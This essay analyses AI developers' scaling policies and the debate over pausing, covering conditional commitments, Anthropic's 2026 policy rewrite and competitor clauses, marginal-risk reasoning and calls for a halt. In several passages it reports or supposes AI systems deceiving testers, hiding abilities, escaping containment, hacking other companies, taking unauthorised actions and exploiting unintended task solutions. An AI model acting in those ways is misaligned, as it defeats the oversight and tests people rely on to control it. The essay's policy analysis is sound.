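People who disagree about timing can agree to the same if-then promise, which is partly why Karnofsky called conditional pauses a good compromise. He hoped to persuade even those who expect security and alignment research to keep up with the risks, or who care more about America's lead over other countries. People can agree on some conditions for a pause without believing those are the only ones, so more can be added later.

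Hubinger also argues that companies and governments give up possible future gains much more readily than gains they already have, so the time to get a promise is before they have the gains it would require them to give up. He challenges advocates of a pause to say when it should end. They can write any condition they have in mind into a scaling policy, but without one they are asking for a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic.

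While models are too weak to take over from humans, Hubinger's plan relies mostly on tests of what they can do. Governments then turn the companies' policies into law. Before models become capable of a takeover, researchers learn to inspect their inner workings well enough to tell whether they are deceptive. A developer whose models fail that inspection may not scale further and has to move resources into understanding them. The policies of 2023 would deliberately leave this last test unspecified, because nobody yet knew how to write it.

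By early 2025, one commentator who found the essay mostly reasonable thought the plan looked worse. About a year and a half after publishing its policy, even Anthropic had not set out the requirements for the level above ASL-3, and durable regulation in the United States looked unlikely soon. The commentator rejected the claim that voluntary policies are "pauses done right" but thought it could be roughly true of policies backed by international regulation. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

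Another weakness of agreeing in advance is that people who think the trigger will never fire expect to give up nothing by signing and have little reason to prepare. If it does fire, they may dispute the test instead of stopping.

Karnofsky answers that even a loose promise can change behaviour. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, an earlier essay, he imagines a voluntary standard with many loopholes and no penalty for abandoning it except having to say so. He argues that the prospect of bad publicity and unhappy employees would still make investing in safety more attractive. His 2026 essay gives some support for this. He thinks Anthropic's policy got many departments to cooperate on blocking attempts to extract weapons advice from its models, and that the company would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. This is good evidence that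 a promise can produce safeguards, but little evidence about whether it can make a company pause development.

### Detection times response

A plan to detect and respond to danger works only if both parts work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has an 80 percent chance of detecting a dangerous rise in risk in time and, if it does, a 70 percent chance of responding adequately. The plan then works in 56 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.7). In the other 44 percent, the developer either fails to detect the rise in time (20 percent) or detects it but responds inadequately (24 percent).

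| Chance of timely detection | Chance of adequate response | Plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 34% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% |

This calculation does not include today's level of risk, which measures only the danger while the developer waits. Low risk today does not by itself make the policy safe, because it does not show what will happen when the danger rises. The developer may also have to succeed more than once. At the odds in the first row, it would get through three dangerous rises only about 18 percent of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

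Christiano thought that very good policies, well implemented, might cut risk tenfold. That reduction would require roughly the odds in the last row, if every failure of the plan led to a catastrophe and every success prevented one. He was fairly confident about detection, and put the chance that Anthropic's proposed ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. He worried mainly about the response, and expected almost all the risk to come from failing to manage dangers people had already noticed. His tenfold figure assumed that countries would coordinate to regulate AI.

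One critic in the discussion found the figure wildly optimistic and, after some argument, guessed that strong regulation would divide the risk by about 1.25. The critic and Christiano disagreed mostly about what a pause achieves. The critic expected good policies to lead to a pause of perhaps a few years, which would not be enough if alignment is very hard. Christiano replied that good policies would then require a much longer pause, and that an industry halted over safety would put vastly more effort into alignment. An adequate response therefore has to include either solving alignment during the pause or not resuming development.

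The two probabilities also affect each other. A late or ambiguous warning makes an adequate response less likely, as Karnofsky's grey zone suggests, and promising a drastic response can make detection worse. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, which would have hurt the company badly. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

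In the same essay, he says he does not believe any frontier developer will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He adds that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies, which he valued for pushing companies to build safeguards and for giving regulators something to copy. This is a reasonable defence of having the policies but a poor defence of continuing development because of them, since the argument for continuing depends on developers stopping if their safeguards aren't ready.

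### Defenders who would prefer a slower world

Most of these writers would slow AI down if the choice were theirs. Christiano thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, and that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk more than scaling policies would. He defended the policies because such a pause looked unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and because he expected the policies to make regulation easier. Even a tenfold reduction would leave a lot of risk, and he thought it reasonable to object to calling a company "responsible" if it causes a 1 percent risk of extinction.

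In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if such AI arrived soon and on something like the current path. He thought that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once, and might spend decades either paused or moving forward in small steps. But he hesitated over the kind of pause that politics might produce. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress on training runs beyond the current frontier would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first. He thought one imposed by executive orders that the next president would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on hardware or algorithms, would be bad. He held both opinions with low confidence.

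Anthropic has taken a similar position as a company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), it said in 2026 that slowing AI development would likely be good if there were an effective way to do it. Anthropic continued to build more capable models after making that statement.

Carlsmith wants societies to "build the brakes", so that they can restrain AI development if safety requires it. He favours something more like a scaling policy than a single long pause. Developers would have to meet safety standards again at each new level of capability, and they would have a realistic way to do so and proceed. He warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting has risks too.

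His own career shows how much the two judgements can differ. When he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, he put the probability that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try.

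He went to Anthropic because he thought he could do useful work there and considered the company good for the world on balance, though without much certainty. A frontier developer can study the most advanced models, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He acknowledged that his shares in the company could bias him. He also thought Anthropic might have to drop out of the race alone, and wished he were more confident that it would.

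Carlsmith's defence is much narrower than Christiano's. The only justification he considers viable for developing superintelligence is that someone else would otherwise build it. He does not think its medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk.

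## The case for conditions that depend on what rivals do

If someone else would build superintelligence anyway, a careful developer that stops gives up its influence over the technology and may not make anyone safer. People who take this view want a developer to promise to stop only if its rivals are equally careful or it is far enough ahead to wait. In a safety framework, this condition appears as a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment, or not pause, because of what rivals are doing.

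Anthropic adopted this position on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its scaling policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change by a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several developers and no single one can keep it low. If one developer paused while others trained and released poorly protected models, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

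Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes the related point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the leader in a race is the most credible one to propose a halt, whereas a company that has fallen behind may seem to want one because it is losing.

### Marginal risk with two companies

The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what would exist anyway. Suppose that only companies A and B can build a model that would help terrorists make a biological weapon, and that neither can reliably block such help. Terrorists need only one of the models. With invented numbers, the chance of a catastrophic attack might look like this:

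| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0% | 10% |
| A continues | 10% | 11% |

If A expects B to continue, A's model raises the risk from 10 to 11 percent, so A can truthfully report that it adds only one percentage point. B can make the same calculation. Both continue, and the world faces an 11 percent risk. Each company admits to adding one point, and neither takes responsibility for the other nine, although they could have avoided the full 11 percent by stopping together. The problem gets worse with more companies, because each newcomer adds even less to the existing risk.

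Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as weighing its own systems against the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Company B's risk is unavoidable for company A only if B would continue whatever A did. If B is continuing because A is, each company is treating the other's risk as fixed when it could help to change it.

The reasoning also applies better to some dangers than to others. Suppose the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, with an independent 10 percent chance at each company. If A and B both continue, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A's decision to continue adds nine percentage points to the risk, compared with ten if B did not exist. A careless rival may therefore partly excuse offering a model whose dangerous help is available elsewhere, but it is a poor excuse for running a model that might escape.

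A's presence can also change how B behaves. If A's progress pushes B to cut back on testing, and B's risk rises from 10 to 13 percent, A has added three percentage points of risk that A's calculation leaves out. If B instead copies A's safety research and B's risk falls to 7 percent, the world is safer with A in the race, even counting the one point of risk that A itself adds. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on its good influence outweighing the pressure it puts on others.

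This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both stopped. A binding agreement can solve such a dilemma. Karnofsky strongly believes the comparison doesn't fit, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would exploit a rival's pause too. To rule out the comparison, he would have to show that these companies would refuse to stop even if everyone else did, and he chooses not to name them.

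### What Anthropic had promised

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research institute. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

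In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the 2026 rewrite in its announcement. First, its tests had become ambiguous, and the slower laboratory studies that might resolve the ambiguity took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. Third, the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the top standard of security for model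 weights, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, so it could have avoided the last problem by defining them leniently. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice was more honest, but it also meant giving up the promise to stop.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

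The difference is greatest at the threshold for automated AI research. There, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models will not make any user, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the AI causes a catastrophe on its own.

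Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is a list of projects. It will fund unconventional security research, systematically examine its models' behaviour, and log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble. It also wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. This work is useful, but Anthropic could finish every project and still be running an unacceptable risk, because the plan does not set a level of safety that the projects must achieve.

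Many of these projects belong to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot meet them. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

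Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a risk report assessing the risk its models pose. The report covers all publicly available models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where it believes its marginal contribution to that risk is small.

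Anthropic must follow stricter rules if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of marginal risk. It must report how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The extra approvals make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

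Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated research) and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. Karnofsky defends requiring review so late by arguing that outside review is experimental and a suitable reviewer may not be available. He also says that Anthropic aims to hold regular reviews well before they become compulsory. Williams and Freund reply that until then Anthropic will in effect be assessing its own work.

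According to their analysis, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if rivals did not match it. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises to go higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It used to commit to security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, but now recommends this for the industry instead. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

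### The promises about competitors

Anthropic sets out what it owes its rivals in Appendix A of the policy, which covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
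| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose it is six months ahead and counts anything over two months as significant. If its rivals keep up their pace, it has to wait at most about four months, even if the safety work would take two years. The size of the lead therefore limits the delay, however large the danger is.

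Anthropic gave a close race with at least one careless rival as its reason for the rewrite, but none of its promises to delay covers that situation. The promise in the table's second row requires strong evidence about all rivals, so one careless rival is enough to cancel it. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and downsides are both small. He opposes a stricter version, such as a promise to pause unless Anthropic has evidence that its rivals are taking a given precaution. Companies know little about each other's safeguards or models still in training, so such a rule could force a very costly pause that nobody thinks is a good idea.

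Anthropic has revised its scaling policy four times since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even where the appendix does not require this. Anthropic called the addition a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The addition responds to readers who thought Anthropic had ruled out a pause, but it does not oblige the company to do anything.

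Under version 3.2, a more substantial change later in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report at any time and must approve the reviewers. Before that, whether a review was compulsory depended mostly on Anthropic's own judgement of its model and its redactions.

In July, Anthropic kept the three situations the same but changed who sees the evidence. The February policy gave all staff with regular clearance the unredacted risk reports, partly so that they could object if the public version hid too much. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must show the full text to at least 200 employees and give other staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. It must also disclose that each redaction exists.

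### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had adopted a competitor clause of its own in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

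OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy in that OpenAI can use it only after a rival releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic declines to promise a halt because it expects that rivals would not join it. OpenAI also has to announce that it is using the clause.

But the third condition is the marginal-risk test again, and OpenAI applies it to itself. In the example of A and B, A would pass if it considered one extra point not meaningful. The fourth condition does little to restrain a company whose rival is very careless. Suppose safeguards are scored out of ten, two companies score eight, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score two. Both careful companies could drop to three and still be more protective than the third.

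Commentators disagreed about the 2025 framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Some experts praised the company for publishing its rules, while others criticised the competitor clause. The clause's future is uncertain because OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026.

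### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and does not see it as a sad necessity. His main complaint about the old one is that its higher levels set targets nobody could meet. Those levels were widely understood to require security against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security ready in time without pausing for perhaps years or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

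An unreachable target does not motivate people well. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The policy did work for blocking weapons advice, which was a hard but achievable goal.

He also thinks that a rigid promise can harm safety if its writers misjudge the future. For example, the push for ASL-3 security focused on preventing theft of model weights, and he worries that it drew effort away from duller improvements that would have protected against many more threats. Burdensome promises that improve safety only slightly can also turn people against safety work in general.

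Karnofsky accepts that it might one day be right for a company to stop alone, and he has written a private document about when that would be. He will not turn the document into a commitment because he has little confidence that he could define those circumstances well in advance. He also expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit.

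Anthropic could have kept the old promise and used its exception when the time came. Karnofsky leans against this because staff can't follow two incompatible plans, and because abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent rivals a much worse signal. He acknowledges that regulators may now dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk. But they may also conclude, correctly in his view, that they can't leave safety to the companies.

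Williams and Freund reached a similar view after a negative first reaction. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would either have honoured it and fallen behind, or used the exception and had a reason to understate its marginal risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and published more. But they also see a loss, because releasing an inadequately protected model in breach of a promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction when a company publishes a risk report in which it calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies the release.

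### The charge that Anthropic broke a promise

Many of the critics agree that the old policy was unworkable, but they object that Anthropic let people rely on it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects much of the evidence, including testimony from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not secure their systems against state-backed hackers.

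Habryka also cites an online exchange in which a critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the company's promise to pause. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he doesn't think that policy is a good reason to do so. He thinks Anthropic should never have made the promise, and he wants the company held to account for it.

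Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but he does not accept that it only made an old exception more visible. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a rival had reached a threshold first or was about to, on the grounds that lowering them would then add little to the danger. He argues that under the new policy Anthropic is willing to reach a threshold first, even if doing so adds a lot to the danger. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic must still delay if it has a clear lead at the highest threshold. But he is right that in a close race Anthropic no longer has to wait for a rival to go first.

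Mowshowitz also argues that public anger enforced the old policy. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against loosening commitments. If they did, a company would face little consequence for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz concludes that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, added that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. He alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation.

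People at Anthropic have answered in different ways. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied making "any kind of U-turn" and said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were advancing rapidly. Hubinger maintains that he was describing where the thresholds were and never claimed they would stay there. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

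Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes the most. He thinks much of the first policy's text, and many statements by staff including himself, made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He calls this "pretty poor judgement". He also agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment. But he disputes the claim about regulation, arguing that the voluntary promises were meant to make it easier for governments to write similar rules into law.

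Anthropic's right to revise its rules is a good answer to the accusation that it broke them, but a weak answer to people who tolerated further scaling because they believed the company would stop when its safeguards fell short. If a developer can rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep, the promise is poor evidence of what the developer will do in an emergency, even if the rewrite is wise.

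### What is left of the if-then promise

Version 3 still contains if-then promises. If a model can help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it found that it could not keep such protections. Anthropic also promises to delay when it has a clear lead, or when all its serious competitors are careful.

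In a close race with a careless rival, however, Anthropic no longer has to stop when risk is high, as conditional continuation would require. It would still have to publish its reasons for continuing and, if those relied heavily on marginal risk, get approval from its board and the trust.

A developer in that position cannot use Christiano's argument, which assumed that companies would respond adequately once risk rose. It has to argue that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer, and the evidence for this has to come from its effect on others. Anthropic can point to the companies and governments that followed its first policy with similar frameworks and laws. But Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now follow it in weakening their promises, without publishing risk reports in exchange.

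In February 2026, Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, so the situation the new rules were written for had not arisen. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that does it real harm.

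## The case for stopping before the thresholds are reached

Some people would halt AI development while models are still well short of the thresholds. They can accept that today's models pose little risk and still object to continuing, because it brings a dangerous model closer and they doubt that developers will know where to stop or how to make such a model safe.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known advocates of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in The Decoder, argues that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth. In October 2026, Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 50 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026).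 He does not think extinction is inevitable. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work instead on specialised systems, such as those for cancer research.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's argument that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, with lethal results. The low risk of present models does not answer this argument, which concerns a system that nobody has built yet.

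People who think the risk is far below 50 percent may still want to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards strictly against far smaller dangers. But according to Carlsmith, how long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls, so even a 99 percent risk would not settle it.

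### The first dangerous model may come without warning

Scher and colleagues oppose delaying a pause because the field cannot reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. A test gives warning only if the safety margin is larger than the jump in ability between tests.

A single large gain in efficiency could exceed the safety margin in Anthropic's old figures. In the earlier example, a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the tests trigger at 100. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most recent progress in AI, cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. An improvement of that size would take a model from 99 units, where it passes the test, to 713, past the danger level. If developers had to train a new model to get the improvement, tests during training could catch the rise partway.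 Those tests would not help if someone found a way to get the same gain from a finished model.

MIRI also expects AI to pass through human level quickly. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If AI improved as quickly at research, a model might be alarming but not yet dangerous for only a few months, which may be less time than a company needs to prepare safeguards. But Go is a narrow game with clear rules, so it shows that such a jump is possible, not that it is likely in research.

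Tests may also fail because of the AI being tested. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes two ways this could happen. A superintelligent AI might deliberately trick regulators into thinking it was safe, or it might be able to endanger humanity from inside a walled-off test environment, in which case even an accurate test would come too late.

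The events of 2026 partly support this argument and partly undercut it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recall that by March, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its Mythos model. AI agents at OpenAI started breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July. These incidents gave warning before any catastrophe, but the models involved already had these abilities, so the warning came too late for a rule that requires safeguards to be ready first.

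The argument that danger could arrive without warning is strongest for loss of control, because a model might have reason to hide what it can do. It is weaker for weapons advice, where ability has risen gradually enough for companies to add safeguards before they were sure they needed them. Christiano was confident that a threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, but he was talking about ASL-3, a fairly early level.

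Scher and colleagues give another reason to stop early that does not depend on surprise. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as the training of new ones, and that takes much more invasive monitoring. Their treaty would therefore ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover new models no larger than some that people already use safely. Scher and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable. People could keep using existing models, but they would go without many harmless new ones.

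### Each step shortens the time left

A developer's tests measure how dangerous a model is, but not how much it speeds up the arrival of later models. Suppose researchers need eight more years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, but companies will build it in six. If a harmless model brings that date forward by a year, the shortfall grows from two years to three, even though the model's risk report could correctly describe its risk as low.

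A model can have this effect by helping with AI research, or by pushing rivals to catch up. The methods used to build it also remain known during any later pause. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, reaching the same level three years later would take about a twenty-seventh of the computation, and a halt that began then would have to cover far smaller groups of chips.

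Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a related complaint when he resigned in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though not fake. Fortune (2026) reported that week that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But a company can pause some of its training without slowing the race much, and on 28 August OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

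The acceleration argument supports a joint halt much better than a halt by a single company or country, which may save little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In the example above, that would cut a three-year shortfall to two and a half years.

Opponents also warn that a pause can make later progress more sudden, a problem *Pause For Thought* calls a compute overhang. Chips keep improving during the pause, so companies can train much larger models as soon as it ends. Developers then lose the chance to find and fix problems in a series of slightly stronger systems. This is a good objection to a six-month pause with no restrictions afterward, but a much weaker one to a halt that also limits chips and ends in stages.

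The defenders' claim that an early pause wastes time raises the question of whether each new model helps safety research more than it shortens the time left for it. If a year of research on the next model is worth two on the present one, a developer could shorten the time left and still make more progress on safety, but nobody has measured how the value of a year of research changes from one model to the next.

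### Thresholds that move as they come near

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, proposes that companies act as if they had written their promises several years ago, because people may get used to each new ability. A model that would once have alarmed them could then seem ordinary by the time it exists.

The post imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause if AI seemed deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some degree of agency. Models have now done all of these things or come close. The post concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have fully implemented them. A model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even if it has not definitely met the conditions.

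These conditions are invented, however, and only partly match actual proposals. If-then commitments date from 2023. In that year's debate, according to *Pause For Thought*, David Manheim suggested a regulator that might test for danger by asking AI systems to hack computers or spread copies of themselves. Hubinger's plan required checks for deception only before models became capable of a takeover, and the trigger in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer was a model that could help a novice build a weapon.

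The conditions about deception and containment roughly match conditions in real proposals, but none of these proposals would have halted development over "some degree" of agency. With hindsight, anyone can invent a promise that companies would have broken by now, or one they would have kept.

The promises that companies did publish are better evidence, and companies have weakened some of them. Anthropic dropped its commitment to security against states when it expected to need that security soon, and OpenAI relaxed its ban on releasing models above "medium" risk. But Anthropic turned on its protections against weapons advice without proof of danger. This suggests that companies are most likely to change a threshold when complying with it would be a heavy burden.

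Changing a threshold can also be sensible. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), expected governments to lower its limits over time, because better algorithms would make models of a given size more powerful. A developer might also raise a threshold after learning that some ability is less dangerous than it feared. Loosening a requirement is worrying when a developer does it because it cannot comply, without evidence that the danger has fallen. A company could guard against this by setting its thresholds early and loosening them only on such evidence.

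### When no safeguard is good enough

Developers can name safeguards for a model that can advise a novice on weapons, build them and test them against attack, but they have nothing comparable for superintelligence. Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling it, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so success with weaker models may be little evidence of success with stronger ones.

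Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still jailbreak frontier models, and the models sometimes lie or exploit unintended solutions to a task despite their developers' efforts to stop them.

In principle, an if-then promise still works when a safeguard is missing, because the developer must stop if it reaches the threshold without one. But the company would then have a very valuable model and might have to wait years for the safeguard. Advocates of an early stop expect the company to change the promise instead, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is a fair example.

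Those who would continue reply that the safeguards are missing because the research is unfinished, and that AI could do much of the remaining work. Scher and colleagues accept that this might succeed if companies were far more careful than they are now. But an AI weak enough to trust may be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may be misaligned. They call it an irresponsible gamble to rely on finding a system that is both capable enough to do the work and safe enough to trust.

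Carlsmith considers that gamble much more promising. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so he sees safe automated researchers as the main way to use any time that a pause provides. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to smarter people. He expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, so that route would require a far longer pause.

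### What the campaigns ask for, and when a pause would end

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a worldwide pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. PauseAI (2024) defines these as models with more than 10^12 parameters (learned numbers), more than 10^25 training operations, or abilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. Companies passed that level long ago, so PauseAI is in effect asking them to stop at once. PauseAI (2026) reports that more than 300 people marched in London in February 2026 to ask company heads to support a pause publicly.

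Other campaigns have made different demands. According to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), the organisers of a March protest wanted companies to promise publicly to pause if the risks became too great. Anthropic had just weakened a conditional commitment of this kind. In October, a coalition including National Nurses United and the Women's March called a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", advertised in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, calls for a treaty and promises a march in Washington once 100,000 people have pledged to come; it has shown 1,056 pledges.

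Members of Congress have also made this demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a law to ban superintelligent models. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a narrower ban. It would prohibit superintelligence but leave companies free to develop controllable tools for fields such as health and energy.

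Hubinger's challenge to people who want a pause was to say when it should end. The main proposals do:

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general models beyond GPT-4 | When developers can guarantee safety and there is strong democratic control |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly after years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse |
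| 2025 superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
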